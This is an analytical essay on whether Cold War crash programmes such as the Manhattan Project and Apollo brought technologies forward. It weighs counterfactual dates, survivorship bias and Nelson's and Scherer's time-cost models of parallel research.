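# Can concentrated, mission-driven funding bring technologies forward? The evidence of the Cold War programmes

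## The claim and what would count as evidence

Mission-driven funding is money that a sponsor gives to reach one stated technical goal, usually by a date, rather than to advance a field in general. The best-known examples come from the Cold War, when the United States government paid for the first American long-range ballistic missiles, the first reconnaissance satellites and the Apollo programme. Apollo put astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, eight years after President John F. Kennedy set that goal. Such efforts are often also crash programmes, in which the sponsor accepts a much higher cost to finish sooner. Their forerunner was the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

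Many writers on technology conclude from this history that a small, able team with a great deal of money and a clear rival will produce a technology years or decades before it would otherwise arrive. People have since wanted to apply this lesson to energy, cancer and, lately, artificial intelligence, for which some propose a new Manhattan Project. The fame of the Moon landing makes it look easier than it is to establish whether the history supports the lesson.

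### The claim in its holders' words

The investor Peter Thiel, a critic of large government, concedes in *The End of the Future* that "the state can successfully push science; there is no sense denying it." He cites the New York Times, which claimed the day after the bombing of Hiroshima that the Manhattan Project had delivered in three years an invention that scientists working alone would have needed "perhaps half a century" to develop.

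Jason Pontin argues much the same about Apollo in MIT Technology Review's *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012). He writes that before Kennedy's speech, NASA planned to proceed in stages over generations, from orbit to a space station and then to the Moon. The new deadline meant its engineers had to solve many smaller problems "decades ahead of technology's evolutionary schedule". Ryan Khurana goes further in Palladium's *The Political Machine Behind the Apollo Program*, writing that none of the capabilities essential for a landing existed in 1961.

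In *Boom*, the technology investors Hobart and Huber (2024) extend the argument to a century of breakthroughs, from the Manhattan Project to Bitcoin. According to the publisher's summary, such progress comes from "small groups with a unified vision, vast funding, and surprisingly poor accountability". They compare these efforts to financial bubbles, an idea Gisler and Sornette (2008) had already worked out for Apollo in *Bubbles in Society*. Shared over-enthusiasm makes people less afraid of risk, so they commit money and careers to projects that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would rule out.

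In *Innovation Starvation*, the novelist Neal Stephenson argues that competition with the communist powers pushed Western engineers to the limit of what they could imagine and gave them a safety net if their first attempts failed. He reports a NASA veteran's remark that the Moon landings were "communism's greatest achievement".

Together, these pieces form a plausible mechanism. Ordinary research funders divide their money among many projects, wait for one result before they fund the next step, and drop projects that look too risky. A sponsor who fears a rival will fund several steps at once and continue after a failure. A small team that is free to make its own decisions can quickly choose what to try next. With such a sponsor and team, work that would have taken decades is done in one.

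### Earlier, larger, or good for the economy

Someone who cites Apollo may mean that the technology came earlier, that the result was unusually large, or that the wider economy gained. Only the first claim is about timelines, and evidence for the other two does not support it.

The size of an achievement doesn't show whether funding brought it forward. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, describes the Moon landing in *Communications of the ACM* as a matter of doing something "absurdly expensive and difficult once". The feat was equally large whether, without the programme, it would have happened in 1975 or in 2020. According to *Are We Under-Bubbled?*, a review in *The New Atlantis*, Hobart and Huber defend bubbles as a whole by arguing that a few massive successes more than make up for all the collapses. That may be so, but the argument is about what the successes are worth and leaves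 open when they would have happened without the bubbles.

The economic claim rests mostly on spillovers, the benefits of a programme to firms or fields outside it. The usual example is the microchip. Khurana calls Apollo an essential early buyer and says the price of a chip fell from $1,000 in 1961 to $1.58 in 1969. Haigh agrees that Apollo's orders mattered, but puts the later price at about $20. He also thinks that a quarter of the money, spent through the National Science Foundation, would surely have done more for technology. Haigh believes that Apollo created a commercial market for chips years before they could compete in uses on the ground. This is a claim about when chips became cheap, and it needs separate evidence from claims about how early the Moon landing was.

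Several of the same writers also blame later economic stagnation on the loss of such programmes, or of the will to mount them. Stephenson fears "a general failure of our society to get big things done". Thiel thinks that today a letter from Einstein would get lost in the White House mail room. Khurana writes that the abandonment of the space programme preceded the decline of American institutions. *Why It Took So Long to Return*, in Persuasion, contrasts Apollo's eight years with NASA's two decades of trying to go back. Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, executives of the software company Palantir, want a return to the Cold War ethos, according to *Our Straussian Techocracy*, a review of their 2025 book in Liberties.

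People were already complaining of stagnation when Apollo was in full swing, which is awkward for this view. Virginia Postrel's *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* cites the management writer Peter Drucker, who lamented in 1967 that economic development had "gone sterile" since 1913. There are also rival explanations. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2011 that America had eaten its "low-hanging fruit", according to the American Affairs review *It’s So Over, We’re So Back*. Haigh suspects that a political turn away from long-term investment both ended the big projects and slowed growth. Even if the stagnation story were right in every detail, it would not show how many years Apollo saved.

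### The date without the programme

A programme brought a technology forward if the technology arrived earlier than it would have without the programme. The time saved is the gap between the actual date of arrival and the counterfactual date, when the technology would have arrived without the programme, and only the actual date is on record.

How much time the Manhattan Project saved depends on when the atomic bomb would have been built without it. If the New York Times was right that it would have taken half a century, the project saved more than 45 years. If physicists and engineers with ordinary budgets would have built it by 1955, the project saved ten. The events of 1942 to 1945 are the same in both cases, so they can't show which estimate is right. The Soviet test of 1949 doesn't settle the matter either, because the Soviet bomb also came from a crash programme, and its builders had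 stolen designs and knew that a bomb would work.

The date a technology would have arrived without the funding is always an estimate, but some estimates are much better than others. A historian can look at what specialists knew at the start, the schedules they drew up before the money came, and how fast similar work went elsewhere on a smaller budget. It also matters who else would have paid. Haigh describes Apollo as spending money to push existing technologies to levels of performance and reliability that would not otherwise have made economic sense. If that is right, the landing may have come decades early because nobody else would have paid for one. By contrast, when a sponsor pays for something that many firms already want, those firms will be working on it with or without the sponsor's help.

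### Remembered programmes and chosen problems

Hobart and Huber's *Boom* is a set of case studies of some of the most significant breakthroughs of the past hundred years. The cases were selected because they succeeded, which is survivorship bias, the error of judging a method by its remembered successes while overlooking its failures. Bayesian Investor raises a related worry in a review of the book, also titled *Boom* (2024), finding the case for bubbles "somewhat true", partly because Hobart and Huber redefine "bubble" in ways that help their argument.

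Scholars have done little to estimate how many failures are missing. The economist Josh Lerner, quoted in *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2023), wrote of "dozens, even hundreds, of failures" for each government intervention that worked. He was writing about public support for entrepreneurs and venture capital, so his ratio may not hold for rockets. *Political Failure* (Kärnä, Karlsson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 7,161 articles in leading innovation journals from 2010 to 2019 and found only a small number with a substantial analysis of political failure.

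An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose governments ran 100 crash programmes, 20 succeeded, and five of those became famous. Suppose the famous five each brought a technology forward by 15 years, the other 15 successes each did so by 3 years, and the 80 failures had no effect.

| Programmes the reader knows about | Number | Success rate | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
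| The famous five | 5 | 100% | 15 years |
| All the successes | 20 | 100% | 6 years |
| Every programme | 100 | 20% | 1.2 years |

In this invented world, the next crash programme has a one-in-five chance of working, and the average gain is a little over a year. A reader who knows only the famous five will conclude that crash programmes work and save about 15 years, a forecast nobody could defend. Hobart and Huber reply, fairly, that crash programmes might still be worth the money if the five were valuable enough.

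The full list of 100 would remove survivorship bias but not selection of projects, the possibility that programmes succeeded because sponsors chose problems already close to solution. Sponsors do not pick goals at random. In April 1961 President Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked whether there was a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". Hugh Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, gave NASA's view that a first attempt at a Moon landing might be possible in 1967 with an accelerated effort. Vice President Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, then named a landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. The government chose the Moon in large part because its experts thought they could get there.

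The bomb fits the same pattern. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar points out in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* that physicists had worked out the essentials of the theory by about the summer of 1942, and that most of what followed was engineering. Mariana Mazzucato wants governments to apply Apollo's methods to social problems. The economist John Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, mainly objects that Apollo succeeded because its goal was specific, its political backing was strong and its basic science was well understood. This is consistent with Khurana's statement that the essential capabilities did not exist in 1961, because NASA lacked a large enough rocket and practice in docking two spacecraft but did not need a discovery in physics. Haigh notes that nobody can schedule a project that depends on fundamental breakthroughs.

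Survivorship bias and selection are easily confused because both make the method look better than it is. A complete list of programmes corrects survivorship bias, which comes from the programmes people remember, but not selection, which comes from the problems sponsors took on. If 25 of the 100 programmes in the earlier example addressed problems whose basic science specialists already understood, and 16 of those succeeded compared with 4 of the other 75, the overall success rate would still be 20 per cent. But the rate would be 64 per cent where the science was ready and about 5 per cent where it was not. Even the 64 per cent may mislead readers about how much sooner the programmes produced results, since other people might soon have solved those problems anyway. Comparing them with problems that were equally close to solution but that nobody rushed would help, but such cases are hard to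 find.

A defender can answer that choosing problems well is part of the method, and this seems right. But it narrows the lesson, because success with problems that were ready to be solved gives little reason to expect the same with one that isn't.

### A large budget and a small team

The claim also combines "small groups" with "vast funding", which seldom go together in practice because money on that scale mostly pays for more people and for factories. Apollo employed some 400,000 people at its peak. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, took only 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion, or about $80 million. Much of the effort went into vast plants for separating uranium and making plutonium. Popular histories celebrate the scientists, but Goldberg (1995) observes in *Groves and the Scientists* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, understood that their work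 was one of many critical components.

One could defend the claim by saying that a small core directs a large industrial workforce. That is a sensible reading, but it describes a different approach, which needs an industry able to build what the core designs. It also leaves open whether the core's small size contributed to the result. Khurana's own example gives mixed support. He admires the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, a small academic group with an exploratory culture that built Apollo's onboard computer, but he also reports that NASA feared the laboratory would miss its deadlines and sent in an engineer, Bill Tindall, to impose discipline. Other teams had similar freedom with far less money. The ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet, cost less than a thousandth as much as Apollo, so its success is evidence for small teams but not for very large budgets.

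Each historical case therefore has to answer the same four questions.

1. What did people already know at the start? If the science was in hand and only the engineering remained, the case supports a claim about engineering.
2. What did the money buy? It might have paid for more routes to the goal at once, for factories, for tests, or for a small group's freedom to decide. Total spending does not distinguish between these.
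3. What did the rival change? Fear of the Soviet Union may have loosened budgets and made failure tolerable, or it may only have settled which goal the government picked.
4. How much sooner did the result come? An answer needs a counterfactual date and some reason to believe it, and where the evidence is thin an honest answer will be a wide range of years.

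## How spending more can save time, and why the gain shrinks

Economists first worked out how extra money affects a project's speed by studying American weapons in the 1950s and early 1960s. Several worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer, who were studying how the armed forces developed aircraft and missiles, picked up a related idea at Bell Telephone Laboratories and published it in 1962. Scherer recalls in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) that they proposed a time-cost trade-off for development projects. The sponsor can have the result sooner by spending more, but should expect each month gained to cost more than the one before.

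Spending more can save time in three ways. The sponsor can put more people on each task, but each addition helps less, because the best people are usually on the job already and newcomers have to learn it. Engineers can also overlap steps, starting the next one before they have learned everything they can from the last. They then work partly from guesses, and the more they overlap, the more work they have to redo. The missile programmes made heavy use of this method, which they called concurrency, starting production, bases and training before development had ended. Finally, the sponsor can pay for parallel approaches to the same goal, because nobody knows which will work. The returns shrink because an extra approach helps only if it beats all the others.

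### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson, one of the RAND economists, illustrated parallel approaches in 1961 with a numerical example about a hypothetical fighter aircraft, and Scherer retells the example. The Air Force has several candidate designs and can't tell on paper which are good. To judge a design, it must build and fly a prototype, which costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance that it is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months.

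With a single prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. The expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50, or 58 months. Now suppose the Air Force builds n prototypes at once and goes ahead with a good one if it has any. The chance that all n are poor is 0.6^n, so:

- expected cost = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6^n (in millions of dollars)
- expected time = 40 + 30 × 0.6^n (in months)

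| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Price of each further month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0m | 58.0 months | – |
| 2 | $88.0m | 50.8 months | nothing (the cost falls) |
| 3 | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $0.65m |
| 4 | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $2.2m |
| 5 | $103.9m | 42.3 months | $4.8m |

The second prototype pays for itself because it so often saves the Air Force from paying to finish a poor design. After that, the cost of each month saved rises steeply. If a month's delay costs the Air Force $1 million, as Nelson assumed, the third prototype is worth building but the fourth isn't.

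Building more prototypes cannot bring the expected time below 40 months. Ten would cost about $150 million and still take an expected 40.2 months. The Air Force would also need 40 months with one prototype if its first pick were good, which has a four in ten chance of happening. Extra prototypes protect against a bad pick but don't speed up the building and testing of a good design, so even an unlimited budget would save at most 18 of the original 58 months.

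The odds that a design is good matter as much as the budget. If only one design in ten were good, building five prototypes at once would cost an expected $130 million and take almost 58 months, the same time as a single $10 million prototype when four designs in ten are good. Project selection can therefore make a sponsor who picks a problem with several promising solutions look much better at saving time than one who picks a problem with few.

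In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended that the Air Force develop several designs in parallel when it wanted a large technical advance, had real doubts about which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Lenfle's (2011) study of the Manhattan Project, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, reports that RAND's researchers thought extra approaches added little beyond three or four.

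Scherer objects that Nelson's example leaves out the obvious cheap alternative of trying the designs one after another. Suppose the Air Force builds one prototype, shelves it if it is poor, and starts on another, up to a third, which it finishes whatever the result. The expected cost is $80.4 million and the expected time is 65.7 months, which is cheaper but slower than any of the parallel plans. This plan also better represents what a patient sponsor would do. Building three prototypes at once instead costs an extra $10.4 million and saves about 19 months, which looks like a bargain, but adding a fourth is a much poorer one.

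### When every approach may fail

In Nelson's model, the Air Force always gets an aircraft, even if it is late and expensive. But research can fail altogether, and Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, modelled the case where every approach may fail. He assumed that a sponsor can choose among many approaches, each takes one period and fails with probability q, their chances are independent, and one success is enough. If the sponsor tries N approaches, the probability of at least one success is 1 − q^N. Ten approaches with a 20 per cent chance of success each give an overall chance of 89 per cent.

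The sponsor can try all N in the first period or spread them over T periods and stop at the first success. Spreading them is cheaper because an early success makes the later trials unnecessary. If each approach costs M and the sponsor tries the same number in each period, the expected cost is

(N/T) × M × [1 + q^(N/T) + q^(2N/T) + … ], with T terms in the bracket.

Each term is the probability that nothing has worked yet and the sponsor has to pay for another round. The bracket is also the expected number of periods the project will last.

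Suppose each approach costs $1 million and has a 5 per cent chance of success. A sponsor who wants to be 99 per cent sure of at least one success needs to fund 90 of them.

| Periods planned | Approaches per period | Expected cost | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.6 | $21m | 5.9 periods |
| 10 | 9 | $24m | 2.7 periods |
| 5 | 18 | $30m | 1.6 periods |
| 2 | 45 | $50m | 1.1 periods |
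| 1 | 90 | $90m | 1 period |

Cutting the plan from 25 periods to 10 costs $3 million and more than halves the expected duration, while cutting it from two periods to one costs $40 million and saves a tenth of a period on average. Scherer calculated that a sponsor who wants 99 per cent certainty of success pays roughly 4.3 times as much to run all the approaches at once as to spread them over 25 periods, and that this ratio hardly depends on the odds of a single approach. For a sponsor content with a 50 per cent chance of success, the ratio is only 1.4. Speed costs the most when the sponsor also wants to be sure of success, as sponsors of crash programmes usually do.

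Trying approaches in two successive rounds gets most of the benefit of working in sequence. Scherer's 2011 paper compared plans of one to four rounds for projects with a low chance of success. Profit rose substantially from one round to two but little after that, while the expected time grew from 1 year with one round to 1.4 years with two and 1.9 with four. Scherer had also found that a sponsor with a fixed deadline should start with few approaches and add more in each period, though this saved only a few per cent.

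The argument so far leaves out learning between trials, which strengthens the case for running them in sequence. A failed trial often shows where to look next, so that later trials have better odds or cost less. A sponsor who starts all 90 approaches on the same day gets none of this benefit, because no trial has finished before the others begin. Teams working side by side may also exchange ideas or spur each other on, which favours running trials together. Scherer expected this effect to be weaker, partly because teams inside one organisation tend to keep to the line their leaders favour. His example was the Air Force's early preference for heat sinks to protect warheads re-entering the atmosphere. If the 90 approaches share a mistaken assumption, the sponsor has far fewer than 90 independent chances of success.

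In Scherer's model, the larger the benefit from each period with the finished technology, the more approaches the sponsor should run at once to finish sooner. If the Air Force thinks that an enemy may get there first, saving a month might be worth $5 million instead of $1 million, and then even the fifth of Nelson's prototypes is worth building. The rival makes the sponsor willing to pay more for each month saved, but the costs and times in the table stay the same.

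### The objection that speed costs nothing

General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, didn't believe there was a trade-off between time and cost. Scherer recalls him insisting at an informal meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the least expensive. Scherer thought Schriever had in mind what he and Peck called the overhead effect. A project's managers, buildings and test stands cost money every month, so a project that drags on costs more. Peck and Scherer's own curve also showed cost rising with development time at its slow end.

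Both men can be right. Nelson's second prototype saves both money and time, and a project that has been waiting for decisions or for its next appropriation can probably speed up at no extra cost. Schriever had seen plenty of slow procurement to compare with his own programme. But these free gains end once the slack is gone, and a crash programme is already past that point.

It is hard to measure where real projects lie on the curve, because nobody develops the same thing twice at different speeds. Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, instead used records of 4,294 completed projects that defence contractors had chosen and run themselves. He estimated how the total work on a project, in years of professional labour, varied with its duration. A basic research project that lasted 1 per cent longer took 1.27 per cent more work. The figure was 1.08 per cent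 for applied research, 0.91 per cent for development and 0.87 per cent for studies of new concepts.

Longer projects cost more in every category, which seems to support Schriever, but they also had different goals from the short ones, and a harder problem takes both more time and more work. The figures therefore don't show how much it would cost to finish a given project a year sooner. The projects were also tiny, typically one person working for a year and a half. The records left out materials and equipment, and labour made up a little under half of what firms spent on research and development.

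Lichtenberg's data are more useful for showing how firms spread their spending when they set their own pace. For projects still under way, firms planned on average 30 per cent more effort in the next year than they had put in per year so far. They tended to overestimate the next year's effort by about 14 per cent, so the true increase was smaller. They committed little at first and more as projects neared completion. The contractors were also worse at predicting when basic research would finish than when development would. A crash programme instead commits large sums early, when its managers know least.

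### The Manhattan Project

Nelson used the atomic bomb to show what parallel approaches could do, and the managers of the Manhattan Project were equally bold in overlapping steps. The project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). An early estimate had been $148 million. At its peak the project took 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of national income.

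The basic physics was older than the project and had cost very little. At the end of 1938, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that a neutron could split a uranium atom, which releases energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split further atoms, they start a chain reaction. The American government was slow to take this up. It first provided money in February 1940, when it transferred $6,000 for materials, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account published just after the war. Before the all-out effort began, the physicist Arthur Compton, in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, put the chances of a chain reaction at better than even and thought it might take 18 months with enough support. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved one in December 1942.

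Scientific questions remained as well as engineering ones. In October 1942 General Groves, who had just taken charge, asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. They told him they knew it to within a factor of ten. Lenfle quotes his complaint that he was like a caterer told to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. Scientists had good reason to think that a bomb was possible, but they had never made more than a speck of plutonium, and nobody could yet say how large the factories had to be.

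A bomb needed kilograms of either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is about 1 per cent lighter than the rest, which makes it very hard to separate. Plutonium had to come from a nuclear reactor. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, reviewed five ways to obtain these materials. Three would separate uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, forcing the gas through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes (gaseous diffusion), or bending a beam of uranium in a magnetic field (the electromagnetic method). The other two would make plutonium in a reactor, using either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons.

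According to Smyth, Conant thought the five methods were about equally likely to succeed and estimated that taking all of them into production would mean committing $500 million. He feared that dropping any one might cause a serious delay. He wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, that discarding some at that stage might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The Nuclear Museum reports that he also admitted to Bush a less scientific reason, which was that anyone whose method lost out might take the case to the country's leading physicists. Conant also saw that the right budget depended on the value of the result. If the bomb would decide the war, he argued, there was virtually no limit to what the government should spend on it.

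He was right to distrust the rankings. Scherer notes that gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge looked best in December 1941. According to F. G. Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (1999), Ernest Lawrence's electromagnetic experiments in Berkeley were going so well by March 1942 that Bush told President Roosevelt they might offer a short cut, while the other two separation methods ran into engineering trouble. In November the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and placed gaseous diffusion behind the pile and the electromagnetic plant. A month later the order changed again. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, Bush (1942) passed on the view of a committee of industrial engineers that gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance, that the pile might be quickest, and that the electromagnetic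 method was impractical at its present capacity.

Bush had hoped in June to be down to one or two methods by then, but he still had three and thought it unsafe to cut further. Economists later recommended a different approach. Nelson wanted the Air Force to run several designs through the early, cheap stages and cut the list as it learned more. Groves, who said to "build both" if one method was good and another promising, took his routes all the way to full-size factories.

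The managers overlapped the steps as well. In November 1942 they decided to take the surviving methods to full scale without pilot plants. Bush's report mentions a ten-stage diffusion plant, due in mid-1943, that would greatly help engineers design the 4,600-unit full-scale plant, but he didn't intend to wait for the smaller one. At Hanford in Washington state, engineers from the chemical company DuPont designed and built the plutonium works while scientists were still doing the research it depended on.

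In the same report, Bush forecast that the whole programme would cost about $400 million. He saw an extremely small chance of regular bomb production before June 1944, a somewhat better one before January 1945, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. The first bomb exploded in a test on 16 July 1945. His date was off by only a matter of weeks, but the programme cost more than five times his estimate. Whenever the managers had to choose between time and money, they accepted the higher cost.

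They came close to missing the date too. By the spring of 1944 none of the separation plants was producing uranium rich enough for a bomb, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was waiting for plutonium samples that more money could not have delivered sooner. The laboratory had planned to use plutonium in its preferred design, the gun, which fires one piece of material into another. But when the first reactor-made samples arrived, their atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of the earlier ones. In a gun, such plutonium would start reacting before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. The gun could still work with uranium, but the project didn't have enough of it, and it had no workable design for plutonium, whose supply looked promising.

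Two approaches that the managers had kept in reserve helped them overcome these difficulties. A small group at Los Alamos had been working on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides, and the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, moved most of his staff to it within two weeks. He had also suggested that the project reconsider thermal diffusion, another way to enrich uranium that the Navy had been developing. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but its product could be fed into the other plants. The managers found that it was best to run thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and the electromagnetic plant in sequence. This sequence supplied the uranium for the gun bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, while the bomb dropped on Nagasaki used implosion.

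In Nelson's and Scherer's models, the sponsor picks one winner and the other successes are redundant. Lenfle's main point is that the managers of the Manhattan Project instead combined methods that had begun as competitors, added one that hadn't been on Conant's list, and moved people between them as they learned more. This suggests that parallel approaches can be worth more than these models imply, at least when their outputs fit together. Each plant produced uranium of some grade that the next could use, whereas two half-finished fighter aircraft would be harder to combine.

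The fear of a German bomb was behind all of this. In December 1942 Bush thought Germany might be six months or a year ahead, though he admitted that such comparisons were close to pure speculation. American investigators who reached the German laboratories late in the war found that the programme had never got beyond the laboratory stage. It had foundered by the middle of 1942, months before Roosevelt approved $500 million for the American project at the end of that year. The German programme therefore affected the American budget only through what American officials believed about it.

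In his memorandum, Conant guessed that the routes' times to production might differ by six months or a year, which gives an idea of how much time was saved by pursuing them in parallel. His guess was too low for at least one of the five routes, since the centrifuge contributed nothing during the war. A project that had relied on the plutonium gun would have had to start again in July 1944. Lenfle thinks that managers under less pressure would have done more basic research first, and that the bomb would then have come years later. This is a judgement about an alternative nobody tried, but a delay of a few years seems reasonable given how much improvisation the project needed.

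Comparisons like these set a fast project against a slower one by the same government, so they don't show what would have happened if no government had been willing to build the factories. Britain had done important theoretical work but couldn't spare the resources while it was fighting to survive. In peacetime, a country that could afford the factories might have had no reason to build them for a long time. The time saved is probably between one year and a few compared with a more cautious wartime project, but it could be ten years or more compared with a world without the war. Most of that larger gain would come from the decision to build a bomb at all, which the trade-off curve doesn't describe.

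## Apollo and the Soviet Moon programme

Apollo is in one respect easier to judge than the atomic bomb, because several groups of engineers and officials had written forecasts of when Americans could land on the Moon before President Kennedy committed the money. Some forecasts assumed an ordinary pace and others a hurried one. They are a starting point for estimating when a landing would have happened without his commitment. Apollo can also be compared with the Soviet programme, which tried to land a cosmonaut in the same years, in competition with the United States, and never succeeded.

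### What existed before Kennedy's speech

When Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May 1961, only one American had been in space, for 15 minutes, but NASA had been considering a Moon landing for almost two years. According to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*, a NASA committee began looking for a long-range goal for human spaceflight in the spring of 1959. George Low, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, lobbied its members for a Moon landing, and they had agreed by late June. That December, NASA's long-range plan put a flight to the Moon "beyond 1970". By the summer of 1960, NASA had named its next spacecraft Apollo and was describing it to industry, while admitting that nobody had approved it.

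Engineers had also started on the hardware. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of Germany's V-2 missile, now ran NASA's rocket centre in Alabama. He was developing the Saturn, which was larger than any other booster the United States was planning but still far too small for a Moon landing. Work had begun on the F-1, an engine with 1.5 million pounds of thrust, and Pratt & Whitney was running three shifts on a hydrogen engine for upper stages. In February 1961 a small working group under Low concluded that a safe landing needed no invention or breakthrough.

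The armed forces had been just as confident even earlier. Logsdon's *Planning for a Lunar Journey* describes an Air Force plan of April 1958 to land a man on the Moon by the end of 1965 for $1.5 billion, using the concurrency that the missile programmes had adopted. General Schriever, whose staff wrote the plan, later recalled that "we had no military arguments" for going. He wanted a target that would give the space programme some focus.

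By 1960 NASA had plans for a Moon landing, but no president had agreed to pay for one. Eisenhower learned of the plans that year and had his science advisers study them. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960) estimated that a landing would cost $26 to 38 billion, on top of $8 billion to fly a crew round the Moon, and found no purely scientific case for sending people into space. When someone mentioned Queen Isabella's support for Columbus, Eisenhower replied that he was not about to hock his jewels, and he left Apollo out of his last budget. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, NASA's head, Keith Glennan, also wanted clearer reasons before spending the $15 billion he expected Apollo to cost. In March 1961 Kennedy also declined to fund the spacecraft, though he added $114 million for rockets. Three weeks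 later the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and within days a CIA-backed invasion of Cuba had failed.

### What the advisers said about the odds

Kennedy wanted to know which contest the United States could win. In *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, von Braun (1961) based his answer on the size of the rockets. The Soviet Union already had one that could put 14,000 pounds into orbit, while the American one-man capsule weighed 3,900 pounds, so he thought the Soviet Union would probably win a race to a space station. He gave the Americans a "sporting chance" of being first to fly a crew round the Moon. But a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviet one, and he doubted that either side had it. He saw "an excellent chance" that the Americans could land first, in 1967 or 1968, with an all-out crash programme.

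Dryden, NASA's deputy head, was more guarded. He thought superior American industry might overcome whatever lead the Soviets had. At a White House meeting in April, he compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and said it could cost $40 billion.

The advisers chose the Moon because a landing was feasible but also hard enough that the Soviet head start would hardly matter. American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* notes that NASA's first estimates pointed to 1967. Kennedy promised only a landing before the end of the decade, and the engineers needed nearly all of the extra time.

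The forecasts from before the speech differ widely:

| Forecast | Landing expected | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force plan, April 1958 | by the end of 1965 | $1.5bn |
| President's Science Advisory Committee, December 1960 | about 1975 | $26–38bn, after $8bn for a flight round the Moon |
| Low's working group, February 1961 | 1968–1971 | $7bn |
| NASA's existing plan, from Dryden's notes, April 1961 | after 1970, before 1975 | $22.3bn for all of NASA over ten years |
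| Accelerated plan, from Dryden's notes, April 1961 | 1967 | $33.7bn for all of NASA over the same ten years |
| Von Braun's crash programme, April 1961 | 1967 or 1968 | over $1bn extra in the first year |

Supporters of the mission gave the lowest cost estimates, and advisers to a president who did not want it forecast the latest landing date. The landing took place in July 1969. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the total at $25.8 billion, including facilities and salaries, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars.

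### The money and the workforce

NASA's spending rose eightfold in five years. The figures below are for fiscal years, in billions of dollars of the time.

| Year | All NASA spending | Apollo appropriations |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.74 | 0.001 |
| 1962 | 1.26 | 0.16 |
| 1963 | 2.55 | 0.62 |
| 1964 | 4.17 | 2.27 |
| 1965 | 5.09 | 2.61 |
| 1966 | 5.93 | 2.97 |
| 1967 | 5.43 | 2.92 |
| 1968 | 4.72 | 2.56 |
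| 1969 | 4.25 | 2.03 |

NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.9 per cent in 1961 to a peak of 4.4 per cent in 1966, and its funding exceeded 0.7 per cent of GDP in the middle of the decade, according to *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023). By Stine's count, Apollo alone peaked at 2.2 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of GDP, so its peak burden on the economy was about the same as the Manhattan Project's. Adjusting for inflation understates this burden. Dreier calculates in *A new accounting for Apollo* that the same share of the American economy would have been $641 billion in 2019.

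Apollo's spending peaked three years before the landing and was already falling when the first Saturn V flew. The Planetary Society thinks this early funding is a large part of why Apollo met its deadline, since later NASA programmes with less early funding mostly fell behind schedule.

Most of the money paid for people in industry. NASA's own staff grew from 10,200 in 1960 to 34,300 in 1965, while its contractors' workforce on NASA projects grew from 30,500 to 376,700, for a total of about 411,000 in 1965. Universities supplied about 7,000 of these people, or 1.7 per cent. Ten companies received nearly 70 per cent of the contract money in 1965. Managers knew that putting more people on each task had limits. Von Braun told Johnson that a second shift would relieve the tightest parts of the Saturn schedule, but advised against a third for development work because tired engineers make mistakes.

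Dryden's two plans also provide an official estimate of the trade-off between time and cost. The accelerated plan cost $11.4 billion more and brought the landing forward by three to eight years, or $1.4 billion to $3.8 billion for each year saved. The true cost per year was probably lower, because both totals stop in 1970, before the slower plan would have paid for its landing, and Dryden attributed most of the difference to paying for the work in a shorter time.

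### How the deadline shaped the design

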